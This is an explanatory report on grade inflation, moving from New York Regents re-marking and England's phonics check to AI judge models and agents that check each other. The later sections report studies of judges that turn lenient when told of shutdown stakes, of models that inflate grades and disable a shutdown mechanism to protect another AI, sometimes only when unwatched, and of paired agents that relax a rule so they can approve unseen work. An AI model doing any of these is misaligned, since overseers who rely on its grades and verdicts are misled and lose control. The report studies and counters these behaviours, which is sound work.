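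| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% | Central for the pilot schools only |
| 2013 | 0.6% | 1.4% | Central for all |

Inflation fell by about 80% when re-marking ended, but the ban came three months after the newspaper stories, and teachers who expected someone to check the next set of scores may have become more careful anyway. The evidence for central marking is better. In 2012 all the schools had been through the same publicity and followed the same ban, but inflation disappeared only in the pilot schools. The city did not choose these schools at random, but their students had similar earlier test results, and Dee and colleagues found no sign of systematic selection. They could not tell whether central marking would have been enough if re-marking had continued.

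### What an undeserved pass did for students

The reforms also let Dee and colleagues estimate what happens to students who get an inflated pass. They compared students who scored in or near the 60 to 65 range before and after 2011, and used students with higher scores, whom the reforms should not have affected, to account for other changes over time.

An inflated pass raised a student's chance of graduating from high school by 16.7 percentage points (standard error 2.1). It lowered the chance of taking the courses required for the advanced diploma by 9.8 points, but this estimate is less precise (standard error 5.1), and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

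The two effects concern different students. Of every 100 students who no longer got an inflated pass after the reforms, roughly 50 retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with the normal diploma. Another 23 never passed but would not have graduated anyway. About 17 lost a diploma they would have received with an inflated score. The last 10 or so studied the material again, passed, and went on to the advanced courses. A teacher deciding whether to raise a 63 to a 65 can easily imagine being responsible for a student losing a diploma. She is less likely to think of the 10, because when a student never takes advanced algebra, it isn't obvious that generous marking was the reason.

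Across the city, inflation added about 1,000 graduates a year and raised the graduation rate in the sample from 75.6% to 76.6%. These figures don't account for any fall in the value of a diploma. If employers or colleges learn that a diploma means less than it did, other graduates are harmed, and a comparison between students in the same city cannot measure that harm.

Research elsewhere also finds both benefits and harms. Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson found in 2016 that Swedish teachers inflated test scores around grade boundaries. Students who benefited completed half a year to a year more education, with larger gains for weaker students and some evidence of higher earnings. Dee and colleagues noted in a 2016 working paper that the Swedish data showed no sign of the harm to learning found in New York. In Romania, cameras in exam rooms reduced fraud, and fewer poor students then got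 into college. But another study found that students whose middle schools had cheated were more likely to drop out of high school later. Perhaps inflation helps mainly when the score itself gives students access to an opportunity, as a school-leaving exam score does but a middle-school score seldom does.

### Incentives or sympathy

Pressure on schools is an obvious possible cause of the inflation. New York City's high schools were subject to a federal accountability system from 2002–03 and later also to the city's own, which graded each school from A to F. Both relied heavily on Regents results. The city also ran a randomised experiment from 2007 to 2010 that paid schools up to $3,000 per union-represented staff member for meeting a performance target. If these incentives caused the inflation, graders under more pressure should have inflated more near misses.

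| Comparison | More pressure | Less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After and before the accountability systems | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Schools that missed or met the federal target | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Schools with a city grade of D or F, or of A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Schools with or without the staff bonus | 41.3% | 44.2% |

In two of the four comparisons the difference is in the opposite direction from the one expected, and in the other two it is tiny. Teachers also inflated 37% of near misses on exams that students did not need to graduate, such as physics, so they were not just trying to get everyone a basic diploma.

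Inflation depended more on the particular group of graders. A school's inflation in a subject in 2004–06 was a good predictor of its inflation in 2007–09 if the same teachers had stayed, but predicted almost nothing if all of them had changed. Dee and colleagues conclude that the best remaining explanation is a common desire among teachers to spare students the consequences of failing, although they say they cannot settle the question.

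This argument by elimination only partly rules out the alternatives. A school could earn the bonus only by meeting a target that combined attendance, course credits, exam passes and graduation. One inflated script hardly changed the odds, so the share *a* that reached the grader, in the inequality from the first part of this report, was close to zero. The bonus had no detectable effect on teachers' absences or students' achievement either. It may have been too weak to change anything, and a stronger or more personal reward might still lead to inflation. The accountability comparisons have a similar limit, because they test the effect of extra pressure on schools that probably all wanted good pass rates already.

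Teachers may also pass students to avoid extra work. A student who fails may have to repeat the course, and somebody has to teach it and explain the result to the parents. A teacher who wants to avoid this benefits from a pass even if it doesn't affect their pay.

Students with a record of bad behaviour or frequent absence were less likely than others in the same school to have a near miss inflated. This suggests sympathy, or a belief that a conscientious student must know more than the script shows, rather than convenience, because teachers who mainly wanted to avoid trouble should have been especially keen to pass disruptive students. The results by school size fit sympathy less well. Small schools inflated about five percentage points fewer of their near misses than large ones, even though their teachers are more likely to know their students. The evidence therefore supports a general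 reluctance to fail anyone by a point or two, somewhat stronger for students whom teachers thought well of, more than it supports favours for individual friends.

This kind of reluctance can still be controlled. The ban on re-marking presumably did not make teachers care less about their students. It made a tolerated habit a clear violation and removed the official occasion for it, and most of the inflation stopped. In the inequality, *s* stayed the same while *q*, *F* and *h* rose. Central marking lowered *s* as well, because the graders no longer knew the students or worked at their schools.

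### Marking only the fails again

The New York rule would have raised pass rates even if every grader had been honest. Graders differ in how they read an essay, so a borderline script passes with some of them and fails with others. Take a script that 30% of honest graders would pass. After one marking it has a 30% chance. If a second grader marks every fail again and the better mark stands, the chance becomes

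0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51.

A third attempt would raise the pass rate to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, without any grader being lenient. This assumes that the graders' errors are independent, and the effect shrinks the more the graders agree with each other. The pass rate is the same whether the rule keeps the better mark or the most recent one, because only scripts that have already failed are marked again.

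Re-marking the fails does correct some mistakes. A good script that 70% of graders would pass has a 91% chance of passing under this rule. But the rule corrects only the mistakes that hurt students and adds to those that favour them. Suppose instead that three graders mark every script and the majority decides. The weak script's chance of passing drops from 30% to about 22%, and the good script's rises from 70% to about 78%. The extra marking improves accuracy in both directions because the decision to mark again does not depend on the first result. New York could have got some of this benefit with less marking by re-marking scripts from 65 to 69 as well as those from 60 to 64, and letting the second mark count in both cases.

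But honest re-marking cannot explain the New York pattern by itself. Honest second marks would scatter, with some well above 65 and others lower than the first mark, but in mathematics and science almost all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. The English results are stronger evidence. A grader who found one missing essay point in a script with 60 would raise it to 64, so honest corrections should have partly refilled the gap at 64. That gap was at least as large as those at 61 to 63. Graders seem to have left a 60 alone because it needed two changes to pass. Dee and colleagues argue that teachers who corrected only the errors that hurt a student, and only as far as the pass mark, were manipulating scores even if they were fixing real errors.

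A developer can reproduce the New York rule without meaning to. Judge models often give different verdicts on the same text, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a pipeline accepts a pass immediately but runs the judge again after a fail. An answer with a 30% chance of passing on each run then passes 51% of the time with one re-run, and 83% of the time with up to four. A school can re-mark a script only as often as its teachers have time, but a program can re-run a judge in seconds. Engineers can also fall into this habit easily, because they may suspect a glitch when a good-looking answer fails but have no reason to question a pass.

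Re-running a judge after a timeout or an unreadable reply is harmless if these failures are unrelated to the quality of the answer. It is also fair to judge an answer again after the model has improved it. If the changes are only cosmetic, though, another run raises the chance of passing just as it would for an unchanged answer. In training, re-runs after a failing grade would also weaken the incentive to improve good work. An improvement that raises the chance of passing from 70% to 90% on a single run raises it only from 91% to 99% with one re-run, so the gain shrinks from 20 points to 8.

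When the judge returns only a pass or a fail, there are no scores to plot, so bunching estimates can't detect this problem. The developer can instead keep every verdict and compare the pass rate on first runs with the final pass rate. The difference is how much of the final pass rate came from trying again.

### Hiding the pass mark

Graders who don't know the pass mark cannot adjust scores to reach it. England tested this idea with its phonics check, in which six-year-olds read 40 words aloud to their teacher, who records which ones they read correctly. Half the words are invented, such as "kigh", according to the education magazine Tes. The check began in 2012 with a pass mark of 32, which teachers knew in advance.

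The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2014) shows a spike in scores at exactly 32, the pass mark, in both 2012 and 2013. In 2014 the department kept the pass mark at 32 but did not tell schools until the checks were over, and the spike disappeared. A blog post, *Good and bad news on the phonics screen* (2013), cites an official report that a pilot study in which nobody knew the pass mark in advance had no spike either. Because the spike appeared only when teachers knew the pass mark, children's reading cannot explain it.

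The effect had partly worn off by 2016, when the results again rose steeply around 32, although less sharply than in the first two years, as Whittaker reported in *Phonics check needs rethink after data shows ‘something dodgy’*. In 2019, Whittaker's *Phonics check pass rate falls for the first time* described another steep rise. The pass mark had been 32 every year, so teachers could easily guess it. Dorothy Bishop, a neuropsychologist at Oxford, told Whittaker that teachers clearly dislike sorting children into passes and fails. She suggested that they might fear psychological harm to the child or a poor evaluation of their own work. The spike therefore does not separate sympathy from incentives any better than the New York data.

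In 2026 the pass mark fell from 32 to 31, its first change since the check began, according to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment*. The official guidance, *Phonics screening check* (2026), explains that the words differ each year and the mark can go up or down with their difficulty. If teachers were still aiming at 32 out of habit, the jump should have stayed there even though 31 was enough to pass.

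The disappearance of a spike does not prove that the scores are accurate. The share of children who passed rose from 58% in 2012 to 69% in 2013, and to 74% in the year the spike vanished. Better teaching may explain the whole rise, but a teacher who doesn't know the pass mark can still accept every doubtful answer, which would raise scores without leaving a spike.

Problems also arise when teachers wrongly think they know the pass mark. In 2012 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, investigated complaints about GCSE English, a qualification that students take at about 16. It concluded that many teachers had marked supervised coursework too generously, with January's boundary for a grade C in mind. The boundary was higher in June, and many students who expected a C did not get one. Raising a boundary can offset average leniency, but it penalises students whose teachers marked strictly.

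Developers can hide a pass mark more easily than the English education department, because they control what a judge model reads. To hide it, they need the judge to give a score on a scale and a separate program to compare that score with the pass mark. If the prompt asks for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", the judge sets the pass mark itself, so developers can't hide it. The pass mark should also change from time to time, and preferably not be a round number that a judge could guess.

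A judge can learn the pass mark from feedback even if no prompt mentions it. If training rewards the judge whenever the work it scores passes, it can learn by trial and error which scores are high enough. A judge whose weights stay fixed, and which never sees the results of its earlier decisions, cannot learn the mark this way. The model being graded may also discover the mark if its own training reward jumps at that score.

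Hiding the pass mark well stops a judge from aiming scores at it, but a judge can still raise every score without knowing the mark. Gupta and colleagues' judges graded more leniently when the prompt mentioned the consequences of the scores. To prevent that, a developer would have to hide the consequences too.

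## Why AI judges mark some models too generously

Judge models can be too generous even when they gain nothing from giving a high score. A judge may score more generously when it is told what a low score will do to the graded model, much as sympathy seems to have influenced New York's teachers. It may also overrate work that resembles its own.

### Telling a judge what its scores will do

Each answer in Gupta and colleagues' experiment was good and safe, a plain refusal, openly harmful, or borderline. A borderline answer might explain which household chemicals react with each other but leave out every safety warning. The three judges labelled each answer under four sets of instructions, producing 18,240 verdicts. The basic instructions told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added a short notice about the evaluation's purpose and consequences. In one, low scores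 would lead to retraining, in another they would lead to permanent shutdown, and in the third, high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

The table shows how often each judge labelled borderline answers unsafe on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Judge | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
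| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The largest drop, DeepSeek-R1's under the release notice, was about 15 answers out of 150. The pattern was much weaker on WildGuard, a second safety benchmark. Only DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient towards borderline answers under all three conditions. Qwen2.5-72B did not become more lenient under any of them, and DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter under the release notice.

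The overall count for the two benchmarks, 58 lenient or unchanged comparisons out of 72, hides this difference. Gupta and colleagues calculate that chance would produce such a count less than one time in a thousand. Their detailed results give 56 instead, from 46 comparisons with more leniency and 10 with no change. The other 16 showed more strictness. Counting ties as leniency makes the test far too easy to pass, since a judge that ignored the notices would score 72 out of 72.

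Excluding ties, a clear majority of the comparisons (46 of 62) went the same way, but the split was 30 to 3 on HarmBench and only 16 to 13 on WildGuard. The comparisons are also not independent, because each result without a notice is the baseline for three of them. If a judge happened to be strict in the baseline round, all three notices would appear to make it more lenient.

It is also unclear what changed the verdicts. Gupta and colleagues did not test a harmless notice of the same length, so the cause may have been the extra text about safety monitoring rather than the consequences. The results also don't look like an attempt to protect the graded model. A protective judge should have been most lenient when the model faced permanent shutdown, but that notice had the smallest average effect, 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for each of the others, including the release notice,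 which did not threaten the model.

Gupta and colleagues' own explanation, a trained habit of avoiding conflict, fits the two safety benchmarks better, but it does not easily explain the results on a third benchmark of ordinary questions, which they left out of the count. There the notices made judges more lenient towards most of the flawed answers but stricter towards refusals, in all nine comparisons, though three of the nine rest on only about ten answers each. A judge that simply avoided giving bad marks should have been more lenient towards refusals too.

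The keyword search that found no mention of the notices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks. It covered only 14 words and phrases, such as "retrain" and "my score", so the judge could have referred to a notice in other words. It is also odd that the search found no matches at all, because the list included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which could easily appear by chance in a discussion of harmful answers. Perhaps the search failed to process the reasoning text properly. Checking this would require reading a sample of the texts.

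All three judges date from 2024 or early 2025. The experiment gives fair evidence that telling such models about the stakes can make them more lenient on borderline answers, typically by a few percentage points. It gives much less evidence about why this happens.

### Judges that protect a colleague

Newer models have also inflated scores when a low score would shut down another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., ICML 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, the model had to grade another AI agent from A to C based on a year of financial results. The results showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, which meant shutdown. In another, the model marked 20 of the other agent's answers, which were bad enough to put the agent below the score it needed to avoid shutdown.

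*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that models inflated scores to keep failing agents above the threshold, though nobody had asked them to protect those agents. The models learned how well they had worked with an agent in the past only from a company file or their own stored notes. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons to count wrong answers as right. Some models inflated scores unless they believed that humans were watching.

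Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. A refusal inconveniences the principal but does not leave the principal with a wrong score. The most striking figure in Kahn's report, 99.7%, is the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash disabled a shutdown mechanism, and it does not measure how often models inflate marks.

Unlike Gupta and colleagues' judge, these models wrote down their reasons in a scratchpad, which the researchers read after telling the models that nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, weighed accurate reporting against protecting its partner. This makes the inflation look deliberate, but Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know why it happens. The models may be playing a role, imitating stories from their training data or applying an overly broad idea of harm, or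 they may have a real preference for keeping other models running. Role-play is quite plausible because the company is fictional and an honest grade always leads to a shutdown.

A later replication with five of the models confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, and models again protected a colleague more if the two had worked well together. The size of the effect was not confirmed, since results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash, their own results had changed too, perhaps because Google had updated the model.

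The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, score inflation did not differ significantly between the two. With 50 trials per condition, the replication could easily have missed a difference of less than about 20 points, but the result counts against the idea that models are especially loyal to other AIs.

This resembles the apparent sympathy of New York's teachers, which was also somewhat stronger for students they thought well of. But teachers develop that sympathy over a year in the classroom, while the model's behavior comes from a file that a developer could leave out. Not every model behaves this way. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang put four models in charge of shutdown decisions and found that some worked around the instructions, some refused, and some complied fully.

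### Why a judge's high marks for itself prove little

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves. Family preference is the same tendency towards the output of models from the same developer or lineage. A judge can show either bias without any information about who wrote the work or what consequences the score will have.

If the strongest model in a group judges accurately, it will give itself the highest scores, so a judge that scores itself above others may not be biased. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of a Llama model and preferred its own 52.3% of the time. The Llama model, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, which suggested that Qwen was favouring itself. But a panel of three outside models preferred Qwen's answers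 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated their own and each other's selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings for itself and for others, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

A short formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's. Let δ be how much better its own answer really is, and let b be its bias towards itself. Chen and colleagues model the chance that it picks its own answer as

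σ(δ + b),

where σ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability and gives 50% for zero. A judge with δ = 1 and no bias picks its own answer 73% of the time. So does a judge whose answers are no better than the other model's (δ = 0) but whose bias is 1. Their scores alone can't distinguish them, and researchers need a separate estimate of quality.

### Checking against a gold judgment

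Chen and colleagues base that estimate on the combined verdict of an outside panel (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), which they call a gold judgment. They define a judge's bias as the share of comparisons in which it picks its own answer minus the share in which the panel picks the judge's answer. Human annotators agreed with the panel on 74 of the 100 pairs of answers they judged.

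By this measure, small models favoured their own answers far more than large ones did. When Qwen2.5 models compared their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a bias of 41.7 percentage points, while the 14-billion-parameter version had a bias of 2.1. In a comparison between two Llama models, the smaller had a bias of 21.6 points and the larger 0.4.

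Much of the bias that AI judges show toward their own answers may come from poor judgment rather than self-preference. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win only 5% of the time against a much larger model's. If the tiny model picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and show a bias of 45 percentage points, even though it has no preference for its own work. A strong judge has less of this problem because it can tell good answers from bad and its own answers lose less often.

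*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to separate self-preference from poor judgment. It compares how often a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts wrong answers from another model of similar ability. A poor judge will accept many of both, so only the excess for its own answers counts as self-preference. In the coin-tossing example, the judge accepts half of each, so its measured self-preference is zero.

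Gold judgments that come from models can also be biased. If the three outside models all favor long answers with many headings, for example, a judge that rates such answers lower will appear biased.

### Adjusting for human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings as their measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts each. Three trained raters scored every answer on qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy, and the nine models scored the answers on the same scales. The researchers then fitted a regression of roughly this form:

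judge's score = A + β × (human score) + γ × (own answer) + λ × (relative's answer) + error

A measures how strict the judge is overall, and β measures how closely its scores follow those of the human raters. "Own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if not, so γ measures self-preference. "Relative's answer" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it, so λ measures family preference separately. The researchers illustrate this with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, leaving out A and λ. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

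In the real data, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than others', mainly when rating faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most models' average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could decide which ranked higher.

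The regression depends on how well the human scores capture quality. If the raters miss part of a real difference between two models, a judge whose scores reflect it may appear to favour itself. The raters gave identical scores 81% of the time, but because most answers got high scores, much of that agreement could be chance. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Still, the main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from models of other families, and when they adjusted for the length of the answers.

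Similar evidence exists for more recent models and for safety decisions. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After a regression adjusted for each judge's strictness and each graded model's failure rate, the judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

### Asking other judges about the same answer

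Researchers can also hold the answer fixed and change the judge, which requires no estimate of true quality. In a medical experiment by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer,

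bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

If a judge puts its own answer second and the others put it at 3.5 on average, the bias is 1.5 positions.

All eight judges favoured themselves. The bias averaged 1.22 positions out of a possible seven, and ranged from 0.32 (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). For comparison, an answer twice as long as another tended to rank about 1.3 positions higher. In a second experiment, the same models ranked whole conversations with simulated patients, and the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

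These rankings reveal biases that win rates miss. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing answers, but it still overrated itself, because the other judges placed that answer even lower. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competition, and the other judges mostly agreed that it was excellent. They ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, and no answer can rank higher than first, so its bias of 0.97 positions is close to the maximum possible. Even this measure therefore depends somewhat on quality, because the best models have little room to overrate themselves.

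Scores and ranks can give different pictures of how a judge treats its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra probably scores every model harshly, so a developer who looked only at the raw scores would conclude that it was hard on itself.

Ansari and colleagues' method measures disagreement, which is not quite the same as inflation. A physician who believes in a certain treatment will recommend it in an exam and give high marks to others who do. If the physician is right and the other examiners are wrong, those high marks are accurate. The same could be true when a model gives its own medical answers high marks. A review by human physicians could settle which judges were right, but it was not complete when the results came out. Still, it's unlikely that each of the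 eight judges was right about its own answers while the other seven were wrong about them.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models grade image captions by all 12, which produced about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 overrated themselves relative to the others. Some models in the LLaVA family also favoured each other, perhaps because they share components and training data. However, the adjustment rescales the differences between judges, so it can make tiny disagreements look large. If all 12 judges scored a model's captions between 0.70 and 0.71, the judge that gave 0.71 would still stand out.

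### Separating family from self

Ansari and colleagues also found a family preference of 1.27 positions, but that figure included each judge's preference for its own answers. To isolate family preference, researchers need judges that never grade their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) met this condition with models from four families. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, making 9,312 judgments in total. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family won, with ties counted as half a win.

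| Family graded | Judge from the same family | Judges from other families | Family preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The last column comes from unrounded figures, so the first row seems to be off by 0.1. On average, a model family won 6.7 points more when the judge came from the same family.

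Comparing different judges' scores for the same family shows that the Qwen and Yi judges both favored their own family by 7.6 points. The raw gap between a judge's score for its own family and its average score for the other three is badly misleading here, because it also reflects how good the answers were. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's the weakest. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% and the others an average of 46.0%, a gap of 16 points, while the Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others an average of 50.1%, which made it look fair. Across the four families, the raw gap had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

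A preference of 6.7 points can matter in a close contest. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten list from the public ranking AlpacaEval, although Awuni and colleagues did not test those models. When they adjusted their result for human verdicts on some of the pairs, the family preference did not shrink.

The order of the answers affected the judges more than family did. In 55.4% of comparisons, the winner changed when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also any family preference in those comparisons, so the true family preference may be higher than they measured.

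Llama had the smallest family preference in this experiment and none in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, although the regression covered older models. The method may also matter, because a judge that must pick a winner between two good answers may decide by its own preferences, while a judge that scores them can rate them equally.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no significant self-preference on average among ten judges, after adjusting for differences in quality and for two judges that gave high ratings to almost everything. Before the adjustment, the judges had seemed to favour themselves. They varied considerably, so some may have favoured themselves while others did the opposite. It is therefore risky to assume that a particular judge is biased, or that it is fair, without testing it on the task in question.

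### Preferring familiar text

Judges favour their own answers even when they don't know who wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the medical questions with each answer labelled with its author's name, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding names, the usual safeguard against favouritism, does little here. The bias was also about the same when the judges ranked the answers without the five criteria they normally had to consider, so the criteria did not cause it.

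Familiarity is a better explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, or part of a word, in a text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave the words in answers from their own model family an average probability of about 50%, compared with about 25% for answers from other families. Controlling for this in the regression shrank the estimated family preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because models from one family could also have similar standards for a good answer, which would make their answers both easier for a judge to predict and more likely to meet its standards.

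Chen and colleagues tested style more directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two Llama models in the same lively style, with little change to the content. The smaller model's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the larger one's from 3.3 to 1.4. Style seems to account for more than half of the bias in this pair, although the rewriting may also have evened out differences in quality. The reduction was smaller in a pair of Qwen models.

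If a judge scores text higher because the text is familiar, it is not weighing a gain against a risk, so the inequality from the first part of this report does not apply. The judge is more like a teacher who sincerely prefers the method she taught in class and would give the same marks even if they didn't count toward anyone's grade.

Chen and colleagues found that training a Llama and a Qwen model on the same data also reduced self-preference in both. This may not make the models fairer judges. If they have the same preferences, each may overrate the other's work as much as its own, and a comparison between them would then show no bias. Any test that relies on outside models has the same problem, because the more those models resemble the judge, the more of its bias they share and the fairer it appears.

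## Models that check or train one another for a shared reward

A judge model that prefers familiar text gets no reward for doing so, but in other systems the scores lead to rewards. Two agents may earn points for checking each other's work, or a developer may use a judge model's scores to train another model, which sometimes has the same weights as the judge.

### Two agents that never see each other's work

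Luo and colleagues studied mutual checking with a game that Shi and colleagues designed. Two agents running on the same model play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code, and the software logs every tool it uses. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.

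Neither agent can send a full log, because a message holds only 200 characters. Five rounds carry about 1,000 characters, while a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000. An agent that follows the rule must therefore reject every time. Afterwards, the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct. Each agent gets 10 points if its own verdict was correct and another 10 if its partner's was, so the two always earn the same reward. Each then writes a private note on what it learned from the episode.

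The agents follow the rule at first. But the partner's work is usually correct, so the feedback marks most rejections as mistakes, and the agents begin to reinterpret the rule in their notes. In the records that Shi and colleagues published, 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, and all 100 running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted unseen work. Across ten models, pairs of agents came to accept each other's unseen work in 93.6% of games.

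### Why approving unseen work pays

Let p be the chance that the partner's work is correct. An agent without the log can expect 10p points from accepting and 10(1 − p) from rejecting, so accepting earns more on average whenever p is above 1/2. The agents in this experiment solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3.

Tirole's idea of tying a supervisor's pay to an outcome that tracks true quality doesn't solve this problem. The game already rewards accurate verdicts, but when most work is good, an agent can be accurate most of the time without looking at the work.

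A developer might try to fix this by adding a penalty, λ, for accepting bad work. Suppose accepting earns +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 if the work is correct and +1 if it is wrong. The expected rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting pays more if 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ). To make rejecting the better choice, the penalty must therefore satisfy

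λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty threshold is about 11 when agents are right 87% of the time (p = 0.87), 36 at 95%, and 196 at 99%. A penalty that works today will therefore be too small once the agents improve. A very large penalty also makes training erratic, because a few rare mistakes outweigh everything else.

The formula shows which choice has the higher expected reward, but models differ in how readily they learn to make it. On the ten sets of tasks Luo and colleagues used for testing, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate of the ten models, and its agents approved each other's unseen work in 82% of episodes. Gemma 4 31B solved 86% of its tasks, so accepting also had the higher expected reward for its agents, but they approved unseen work in only 14% of episodes.

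### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues' training method, PROVE, rewards a verdict according to the evidence the agent had when it decided. A simple program checks whether the complete log arrived.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns one point more than accepting, whatever p is. An accurate verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without it, so rejecting everything does not earn the highest reward when logs can be sent. The agents still see the original points and feedback during training, and only the program that adjusts their weights uses the new reward.

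PROVE also credits each step separately. A verdict gets its own reward from the table, a message gets the average reward of the two verdicts it may influence, and a private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. The steps an agent takes to solve its own task earn +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if not. The agents play the same tasks four times, and the program then compares each step with the same step in the other three plays.

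Suppose that at a certain point, three of the four plays contain an unsupported acceptance, which scores −1, and the fourth contains a rejection, which scores 0. Training then makes the rejection more likely and the acceptances less likely. If the program gave each play only one total score, a play with one unsupported acceptance would score higher than plays with two, and training would reinforce that acceptance along with the rest of the play.

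However, if all four plays contain an unsupported acceptance at the same point, they all get the same reward and the agents learn nothing from that step. PROVE therefore depends on episodes in which some agents still reject. Luo and colleagues trained on games of six episodes, which cover the period when the untrained agents first begin to approve each other's work without seeing it.

### What the training changed

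After 192 training games with Qwen3.6-27B, Luo and colleagues tested the model on the ten new sets of tasks. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log.

| Test | Untrained pair | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, ten episodes | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Reworded rule, six episodes | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Messages of 100 characters, six episodes | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Messages of 400 characters, six episodes | 51.7% | 1.7% |
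| Original game, only one agent trained | 65.0% | 8.5% |

In the original game, that is a fall from 65 episodes in 100 to one. The agents' success at their own tasks hardly changed, going from 87.0% to 86.5%, although the 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of about five points. Rewarding the task-solving steps seems to have helped maintain this success. A version of the training that left them out reduced task success from 85.8% to 80.8% after four rounds of updates, compared with 86.7% for PROVE at the same stage.

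The trained agents still sometimes relaxed the rule in their notes. When feedback marked a rejection as wrong, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. But they made an unsupported acceptance after only 9% of these notes, compared with 72% for the untrained agents.

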